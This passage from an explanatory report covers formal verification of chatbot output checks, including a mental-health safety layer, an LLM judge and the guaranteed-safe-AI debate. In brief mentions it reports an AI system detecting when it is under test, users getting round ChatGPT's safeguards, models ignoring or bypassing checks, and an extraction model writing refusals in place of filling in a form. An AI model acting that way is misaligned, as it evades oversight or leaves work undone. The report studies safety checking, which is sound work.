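- **No reinforcement.** In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

Much of the full text defines terms. "I can't take it anymore" can indicate a crisis if it refers to the user's life, but not if it refers to a breakup. "Call a crisis line" does not satisfy the first rule, because the reply must contain one of the two numbers. "1,200 calories is too low" counts as giving a numeric target, even though the chatbot is advising against that target. The medication rule misses doses in replies that name no medicine, so if a user names some tablets and the chatbot answers "take two of them tonight", the reply passes.

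If a reply breaks only the referral rule, the layer keeps it and adds a line suggesting professional help. If it breaks any of the other three, the layer blocks it and shows a fallback message.

### Sixteen facts and a formula

In slightly simplified form, the crisis rule is:

(crisis_indicated or acute_distress or lethal_means or medication_quantity or context = self-harm) → recognised_resource

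The first four facts are about the user's message: whether it expresses thoughts of harming oneself or others (or describes steps towards it), shows a sudden rise in distress, mentions lethal means, or asks about quantities of medication. Suppose a user writes, "I've started hurting myself again, but I don't want to die." Even if all four facts are false, the context is self-harm, so the reply must contain 988 or 911. A reply that only recommends a therapist would satisfy the referral rule but break the rule requiring one of these numbers.

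The layer records sixteen facts about each conversation. One of them, whether the reply validates the user's emotions, is used only for audits and not in the four rules. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracts fifteen of the sixteen, and a text search checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911. The search is reliable but ignores context, so a reply that said "don't bother calling 988" would satisfy the crisis rule.

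The team used the solver Z3 to prove seven properties of the rules, including that disordered eating by itself never triggers the crisis rule. Several of the others nearly restate the definitions, so the proofs are most useful after a revision to the rules, when Z3 can check within seconds whether the properties still hold.

A separate program checked all 393,216 possible combinations of facts (1,024 for the message times 384 for the reply). It confirmed that each combination leads to exactly one outcome, and that a reply passes if and only if it breaks no rule.

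These checks do not cover whether the extracted facts are true, the text search works, or the rules are clinically sound. For example, a reply that gave a user in London the correct British helpline would break the crisis rule, but the solver would report no problem.

### Agreement between clinicians

The two trainees independently read 94 user messages. For each, they marked which rules were relevant to judging a reply and how severe the user's condition was.

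| Judgement | Same answer | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources relevant | 80 of 94 | 0.59 |
| Referral relevant | 76 of 94 | 0.50 |
| Medication relevant | 93 of 94 | 0.88 |
| No reinforcement relevant | 85 of 94 | 0.72 |
| Severity, on five levels | 59 of 94 | 0.51 |

The medication figure is uncertain because the rule was relevant to only about five messages. The severity ratings differed by at most one level for 89 of the 94 messages, but a one-level difference can change whether the referral rule applies.

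The trainees agreed fully on 41 messages. For 52 others, the team used the more experienced trainee's answers wherever the two differed, as both trainees had agreed in advance. They settled the last message in a meeting. Recalculating the results with the other trainee's answers changed some figures by up to 9.8 percentage points but reversed no conclusions.

The team also used disagreement to improve the rules. In a pilot with 19 of the messages, agreement was lowest on the crisis rule, partly because nobody had decided whether "harm to self" included self-injury without suicidal intent. One trainee settled this by writing that a conversation about self-harm requires a crisis resource, but one about disordered eating does not by itself. The team added "or context = self-harm" to the formula and proved that it made the exception for disordered eating.

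The formula now treats every such case alike, but another clinician might have decided differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

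Interviews showed that the psychiatrists were applying different standards. One gave 92% of the replies a score of 2 out of 5 for respecting the limits of a chatbot's role, because few of them reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy. A formula could express either standard, but averaging the psychiatrists' scores would not reflect either one.

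Clinicians can agree much better when the questions are concrete. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations using a 30-item form about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which the three psychiatrists reached only 0.15 overall. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, which may have raised their agreement. The result shows that clinicians can apply a detailed rule consistently, but not that they would have written the same rule.

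### The formal layer and an LLM judge

Lyu and colleagues also used Llama-3.3-70B as an LLM judge. It received the full text of the rules and decided directly whether each reply broke them. The test used 294 conversations, each with one message and one reply. The trainees had marked 94 of the messages, and the other 200 were selected to cover harmless questions, open crises, indirect requests and the less common rules.

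The layer and the judge reached the same outcome in 104 of the 294 conversations (35%). The judge gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs, so random variation does not explain their disagreement in the rest.

| Result | Formal layer | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with 988 or 911 that it flagged for lacking a crisis resource | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| False alarms on the crisis rule, against the trainees' labels | 39 of 81 | 23 of 81 |
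| Missed violations of the crisis rule | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked in conversations selected as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that changed between runs with random sampling switched on | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Time per conversation | 14 seconds | 4 seconds |

In the first row, the judge misapplied the rule even though the model could usually identify the relevant fact. When the same model extracted the facts for the formal layer, it reported a recognised resource in 54 of those 55 replies. Letting the judge write out its reasons barely helped, as it still flagged 54 replies. It may have treated a rule that applied to the conversation as one that the reply broke.

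The no-reinforcement rule fits that explanation. The judge flagged 106 replies under this rule. The team examined 20 of them, and 19 neither gave a numeric target nor affirmed the behaviour. Letting the model give reasons helped here, reducing flagged replies from 106 to 35.

The layer's zero in the first row follows from its design, because finding the number with the text search satisfies the formula. The judge did not receive the search result, so the comparison on this rule is not perfectly matched.

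The layer raised more false alarms than the judge on the crisis items that the trainees labelled. The sample is too small to show which of the two misses fewer crises, because with two misses in 13, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 42%.

The fail-closed default caused at most two of the layer's 39 false alarms, since only two of the 294 outcomes would have changed if undetermined facts had triggered no rule. The rest came from crisis signals or self-harm contexts that the model had marked as present. Either the model marked these too often, or the rule covers more cases than the trainees had in mind.

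The requirement for a literal number also led to many blocked replies. Two of the five chatbot models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, never gave 988 or 911 in this sample, and the layer blocked 92 of their 115 replies. A developer could probably prevent many of these blocks by telling the chatbot to include the number.

Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and other judges have performed very differently. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge flagged 77% of 207 cases in which an agent might have broken a policy, while human annotators flagged 20%. By contrast, the judge tested by Bentley and colleagues reached 0.81 agreement with the clinicians' consensus, slightly better than the clinicians' agreement with one another. The 55 unwarranted flags are therefore evidence only about one model and prompt.

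An advantage of the layer is that its errors are easier to trace than the judge's. All 37 of the layer's outcomes that changed under random sampling could be traced to particular facts, whereas the judge's 30 could not. In one conversation, the layer missed a numeric target because the model had answered "false" to the question about it. A developer who finds such an error knows which question to rewrite, but rewriting it can cause new errors.

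### A revision that increased blocking

To measure false alarms on new material, the team used 500 prompts from *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Its developers had a language model rewrite harmful health requests as harmless ones that still looked risky, and kept a prompt if at least four of seven moderation models classified it as harmless. The prompts cover seven subjects, including self-harm, health privacy and medical misinformation, so many have nothing to do with a mental-health crisis. Most blocks on this set are probably false alarms, although some replies may have warranted blocking.

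Lyu and colleagues ran the layer on these prompts before and after revising the rules. In the revision, they added the self-injury clause, narrowed the definition of acute distress, and counted difficulties in daily life only if linked to the user's mental state. They also reworded the questions the model answers to extract the facts.

The new version looked better overall on the messages the trainees had labelled. The layer correctly found no crisis signal in 61% of non-crisis messages, up from 28%, although it detected only 83% of crisis messages, down from 94%. On the 500 new prompts, however, the share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0%.

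Because the layer stores the extracted facts, the team could apply each version of the rules to each set of facts:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the old questions | 30 blocked | One outcome changed |
| Facts from the new questions | 74 blocked | 80 blocked |

Changing only the rules had almost no effect. Changing only the extraction questions raised the number of blocked replies from 30 to 74, and changing the rules as well raised it by another six.

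Most of the increase came from the reworded question about acute distress. In 56 conversations, the model left acute distress undetermined and gave its answer in an invalid format. A repair program corrected the format, and the fail-closed default then treated acute distress as present. The layer therefore classified all 56 conversations as crises and blocked the replies because they contained neither 988 nor 911. In the other 444 conversations, it blocked 24 replies (5.4%), a slightly smaller share than before the revision (6.5%).

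Running the solver could not have revealed this, because the rules handled the facts as intended. The labelled messages did not reveal it either. An organisation that changes an extraction question therefore needs to rerun the whole check on fresh examples, even if the formulas stay the same.

How much a rule changes outcomes also depends on the extractor. The self-injury clause changed 5 of the 294 outcomes when the facts came from the old questions, and 42 when they came from the new ones.

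### The cost of failing closed

After the revision, only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged. The layer added a referral to 364 others. In 359 of these, the model had left the user's distress or impairment in daily life undetermined, so the default value of "high" applied. Someone who asks about the privacy of medical records may show no sign of distress, and the extraction prompt does not specify whether the model should then answer "none" or "undetermined". Clarifying this might prevent many of the added referrals, but the team has not tested it.

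The team did calculate what would happen if the layer treated the same undetermined facts differently:

| Treatment of undetermined facts | Replies kept | Replies blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the more dangerous value | 420 (56 of them unchanged) | 80 | 0 |
| Let them trigger no rule | 476 (471 of them unchanged) | 24 | 0 |
| Send the conversation to a person | 56 | 13 | 431 |

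Human review would be impractical with this extractor because 86% of these conversations would go to a person. The figure was 14% for the 294 conversations, which mostly concern mental health.

Letting undetermined facts trigger no rule gives the best results in the table, but the prompts were chosen to be harmless, so they cannot show how many crises this policy would miss. The team has no evidence on whether the fail-closed default catches crises that the alternatives would miss. The researchers, who had chosen that default themselves, showed the two trainees these drawbacks and gave them three options, and both trainees kept the default.

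A false alarm can also harm the user. The layer may replace a supportive reply with a fallback message whose wording nobody has evaluated. One of the psychiatrists Jafari and colleagues interviewed warned that a safe but cold or generic reply may lead someone to close the chat and not try again.

### Extraction errors that the default cannot catch

The fail-closed default does not help when the model returns a definite but wrong answer. The layer checks one message and one reply at a time, so if a user mentions suicidal thoughts and three messages later asks an ordinary question about sleep, the model could reasonably classify the last message as showing no crisis.

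In a companion study, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), the same model classified 200 prompts. It failed to return usable answers for eight, all of them among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm. In those cases it wrote a refusal or a supportive message to the user instead of filling in the form. The mental-health layer gives the model a second attempt and then excludes any conversation whose answers it still cannot read. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a live service must decide whether to send the chatbot's reply in such cases. Sending it could release unchecked replies to the users most at risk.

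Lyu and Rahmani also tested extraction on the same prompt paired with two different replies. In 291 of 481 pairs, the model's answers about the prompt itself differed. The mental-health layer also extracts facts about the message and the reply in a single call, so a reassuring reply might make the model less likely to mark the message as a crisis. Extracting the message facts before showing the model the reply would prevent this, although any mistake in them would then affect every reply to that message.

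Nobody has measured how accurate most of the layer's facts are. The trainees marked which rules were relevant to each message, not whether each fact was true, and of the nine facts about the reply, only the presence of 988 or 911 has a reference answer. Lyu and colleagues tested only one extractor and had two clinicians settle all the rules. They conclude that the layer is not ready for public use, mainly because it left so few harmless conversations untouched.

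## Measuring the check and stating what a pass means

A check can give poor verdicts even when each part works well on its own test, as the mental-health layer did when correct rules received badly extracted facts. To measure the whole check, an organisation has to run it on real outputs and compare the verdicts with labels from people who know the policy. They should label each output before they see the verdict, because a reviewer who knows the software's answer tends to agree with it. The sample should include outputs that the check failed to process, since a live service has to handle those too.

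### False approvals, false alarms and deferrals

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 break a rule. The check detects 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other replies. It flags 95 violations and 495 compliant replies, so only 16% of the 590 flagged replies are violations. Compliant replies are 99 times as common as violations, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

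The proportion of alarms that are real depends on how common violations are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 replies broke the rule, the same check would flag 1,400, of which 950 (68%) would be real violations. A supplier that tests its check on a sample where half the outputs are violations will report a much higher proportion than a customer will see.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The check is right on 95% of the 10,000 replies, but a program that approved everything would be right on 99%. Amazon's soundness measure has a similar weakness when violations are rare. An organisation should therefore report the two error rates separately, each as a share of the outputs where that error could occur.

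Many checks also send doubtful cases to a person. The 590 flagged replies might divide like this:

| | Passed | Blocked | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 replies that break the rule | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| 9,900 replies that meet it | 9,405 | 95 | 400 |

The detection rate is 95% only if the staff recognise all 15 violations among the 415 replies they receive. If they are busy and approve everything, it falls to 80%. The organisation should report the 415 deferrals separately and measure how well the staff judge them.

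### What zero failures establish

A test with no false approvals does not show that the false approval rate is zero. If the check wrongly approves a share *p* of violating outputs, the chance of seeing no false approval in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)^n. With 300 tests, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%:

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05

If a check catches all 300 violating outputs in a test, the result rules out a miss rate above about 1% at 95% confidence. For larger samples with no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of violating outputs tested, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

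Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give a looser version of this inference in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They suggest that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three failures per million miles. The paper adds that the inference assumes conditions stay the same, and may fail if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

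The 300 outputs must all be violations. If 1% of replies break the rule, staff would have to label about 30,000 random replies to find that many. Collecting violations from the flagged replies would be quicker, but it would fill the sample with violations that the check has already caught. Experts can write violating replies instead, as long as the organisation reports those results separately, because the experts may not think of the mistakes that the assistant actually makes.

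The tests also have to be independent. If someone produces 300 replies by rewording ten originals, the check may treat all 30 versions of each one alike. In the worst case, the sample counts as only ten tests, and the false approval rate could be as high as 26% even if the check wrongly approves none of the replies.

Labelling a random sample of passed replies is also useful, but it measures only how often passed replies break the rule. If staff find no violations in 300 passed replies, at most about 1% of passed replies break the rule. In the example above, 1% of replies broke the rule before checking, so this result would not show that the check helps.

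### Writing the claim

Suppose a hospital tests its metformin check and finds no false approval in 300 violating replies. It could write:

> Since 1 October 2026, we have checked every reply from our patient assistant against version 4 of the metformin rule. The rule forbids recommending a product that contains metformin if the patient's latest eGFR is below 30, missing or more than 12 months old. Version 7 of our extraction model identifies recommendations. We take ingredients from the September drug dictionary and eGFR results from our own laboratory. Two pharmacists labelled English-language replies to adult outpatients without seeing the check's verdicts. The check passed none of the 300 replies that broke the rule, so at 95% confidence it passes at most about 1% of such replies. Of 2,000 replies that met the rule, it blocked 20 and sent 80 to a pharmacist. We have not tested the check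 on other languages or on inpatients.

A passed check on one reply then means only that the reply satisfies version 4 of the rule, given the facts the software recorded. The test results indicate how often those facts are wrong in a way that matters. Neither shows that metformin is a good treatment for the patient.

The claim "Our assistant is provably safe" omits what the proof depends on. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists these dependencies as a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions, and a match between the formal version and the deployed system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) states that when formal verification supports a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, the evidence should cover the soundness of the proofs, the quality of the tools, the match with the real system,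 and the assumptions. A proof about the metformin monitor would not cover the extraction model, the source of most of the remaining doubt.

Omissions of this kind matter even in software without a language model. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with random inputs. This testing found a buffer overflow, an error that lets a program write outside the memory reserved for it. An account quoted by jmason.ie (2026) mentions two bugs, both outside the proofs. One was a way to make the program stop serving its users, which no specification had ruled out. The other was the overflow, which was in the C++ runtime that the proofs assumed to be correct.

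### When to test again

The hospital's claim specifies versions because its results apply only to the combination the pharmacists tested. Changing any part can alter the error rates.

| Change | What may go wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | The new formula allows something that the old one blocked | Use a solver to find cases where the two differ, then rerun the whole check |
| The assistant's model | The extractor misreads the new model's phrasing | Label fresh replies from the new model |
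| The extractor or its prompt | The same reply produces different facts | Rerun the old test set and label new replies |
| Medical guidance | The check correctly applies an outdated rule | Update the rule and relabel the old test cases |
| The drug dictionary or laboratory system | A product is missing or a unit has changed | Test the lookups and the boundary values |

Relabelling is easy to forget. If new guidance raised the metformin threshold and the hospital kept its old labels, an outdated check would score perfectly and a corrected one would appear to raise false alarms.

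Replacing the assistant with a better model can also make an unchanged check look worse. If violations fall from 100 to 50 in 10,000 replies, the check will flag about 545 replies, and only 9% of the alarms will be real, down from 16%. Staff may start to ignore the alarms. The hospital could reasonably accept a slightly lower detection rate to get fewer false alarms, but it would have to measure that trade-off on the new model's replies.

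Some changes are unannounced, such as when patients start using the assistant in another language. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that an autonomous car monitor whether the assumptions behind its safety argument still hold, and switch to a backup if they don't. The hospital could similarly track the share of undetermined facts and the language of each conversation, and send replies outside the tested population to a pharmacist.

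### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want much stronger assurance than sampling can give. They argue that testers can miss serious failures, that an AI system might detect when it is under test, and that attackers may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. The paper proposes "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three components:

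- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The checks an organisation can run on outputs today mostly lack a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, such as "The assistant never recommends metformin when eGFR is below 30". Checking "The assistant never harms a patient" would require a model of what patients do with the advice and how their bodies respond, because that requirement concerns outcomes.

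The paper grades specifications from 0 (none) to 7 (everything that humans might want, in every context). Level 7 is an ideal that nobody has reached. An LLM judge that reads a written policy is at level 2. Handwritten rules for limited properties, such as the refund rule, are at level 3. A formula whose facts come from a language model roughly fits level 4, which combines logic with learned components that link human concepts to the world.

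Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications are hard to write for open-ended settings, such as a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Checking a rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm might work in ordinary use, but it can fail once a system optimises against it.

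### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers formally verified properties of the onboard software, but this gave no guarantee about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

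His other objections concern the world model. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. Predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating whole bodies for years. Even with a good model, nobody could collect enough data about a particular body to run it. Modelling misinformation may be even harder, because the chatbot's developer can't know whether a user will post a reply online, put it in a speech or ignore it. A true statement can also mislead when someone repeats it out of context.

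He adds that people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the system that answers is the one the company's proof describes, even if the company publishes a valid proof. The hospital's claim has the same weakness, since outsiders have to trust that the hospital runs version 4 of the rule.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps supports only 0.999^1000, or 37%, confidence. Second, an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. Third, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

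The first reply is correct, but the 37% figure shows that an accurately stated guarantee may be too weak to be useful. The second shows at most that good models could exist inside a powerful AI, and people might still be unable to inspect them in time. The third is a good reason to write assumptions down, but an organisation can do that without attempting a proof.

Dickson also criticised proposals by Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark. Omohundro responded in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. His immediate aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks, for example with hardware that provably does not leak cryptographic keys. Another commenter thought Dickson had overstated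 the proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that is much easier than proving that any given DNA is harmless.

A third commenter accepted that a program can come with a proof of its own behaviour, but doubted that anyone could prove it harmless to everything else. The commenter's example was a program that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a remote database server by sending it a series of ordinary requests. To rule this out, the proof would have to describe every system the program might affect.

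Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a guarantee. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence without at least a quantitative limit on its risk, and compares this to the rules for selling drugs. But regulators approve drugs largely on the evidence of clinical trials, which test only a sample of patients. Dickson accepts rough estimates of failure rates but objects to calling them guarantees.

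### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The strongest recent evidence for Omohundro's side comes from ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification firm. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than people could write by hand or read.

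The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. A fuzz test without crashes, like the 300 clean replies, covers only the inputs tried, while the proofs cover every input up to the size limit. While building the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes.

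EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where the tests call the libraries, and assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They establish that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, but generally not that a library's answers are correct. However, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows its published standard.

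This worked because "the program doesn't crash" has the same exact meaning for every library, and the program's inputs are bytes. "The reply recommends metformin" has no exact definition in terms of bytes, so making proofs easier to produce would do little to improve the least certain part of the hospital's check.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

Dickson predicted that AI would help with proving theorems before it helped much with modelling and specification. As of late 2026, the prediction looks largely right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. In one benchmark they cite, frontier models' formal descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the code. When Claude was asked to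 describe a particular database's software, it largely reproduced a specification from the appendix of a well-known paper. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

One of their examples shows how a bad translation can make a false statement provable. The original statement is that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, which is false because the correct value is 45. The translator made *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition never holds and the translated statement can be proved. A vacuous rule that never blocks a refund has the same fault.

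Small programs are much easier to specify. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark of short programs, and proved programs correct against accurate reference specifications for 87.5%.

Work on verifying limited, exact properties is therefore advancing quickly. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the renewed interest mainly to AI coding, because people no longer fully understand the programs they deploy and AI makes proofs easier to produce. The more ambitious work, which needs a trustworthy model of how people and societies respond to an AI system, has no comparable result. A speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI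 itself.

### Symbolic certification or a learned judge

*Position*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, makes a narrower case for formal methods. It recommends that a symbolic program check every output of a neural network when exact constraints exist, checking a solution takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. Its main argument is that accuracy describes a set of outputs, so even 99.9% accuracy gives no way to tell whether a particular answer is wrong, while a symbolic check gives a verdict on each answer.

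The paper's main evidence comes from Sudoku. One neural solver broke the rules on about 10.5% of puzzles harder than its training examples, even with 4,096 attempts at each. A simple program can detect those failures and pass the puzzles to a conventional solver, so every final answer is correct.

The first of the four objections that *Position* answers is that larger models will eventually stop making mistakes. It cites GPT-5's score of 33% on a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles, but GPT-5 is now old, so the score is weak evidence about scale. The economic argument is stronger, because checking a finished grid takes less than a microsecond and there is little reason to rely on a large model for it.

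Another objection is that a model can call a solver itself when it needs one. The paper replies that models sometimes answer without calling the solver, mistranslate the problem or ignore the result. The surrounding system should therefore run the check every time, and the model should be unable to bypass it. This matches Ferrando's condition that every action go through a checkpoint.

The third objection is that real constraints are messier than those of Sudoku. *Position* recommends enforcing the exact constraints symbolically and leaving the rest to learned models. For example, in drug discovery a program can enforce the rules of chemical bonding while a neural network estimates toxicity. The result is a partial certificate, which is useful as long as nobody presents it as evidence that the drug is safe.

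The last objection is that a strong learned judge, or a model that translates problems into logic, could make the symbolic checker unnecessary. *Position* argues that translation still needs a reliable checker at the end, and that learned judges approve too many wrong answers to keep violations below 1%. An organisation can test a judge against that threshold. If the judge approved none of 300 independent violating replies, it would probably meet the threshold for replies of that kind, but this would not prove that its verdict on the next reply was correct.

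A program can read the digits in a Sudoku grid directly, so the symbolic check has no extraction step. The metformin check depends on a language model to decide whether a reply recommends the drug, so its soundness is also probabilistic by the standard that *Position* applies to learned judges. The hospital needs the same 300 labelled violations to measure that soundness.
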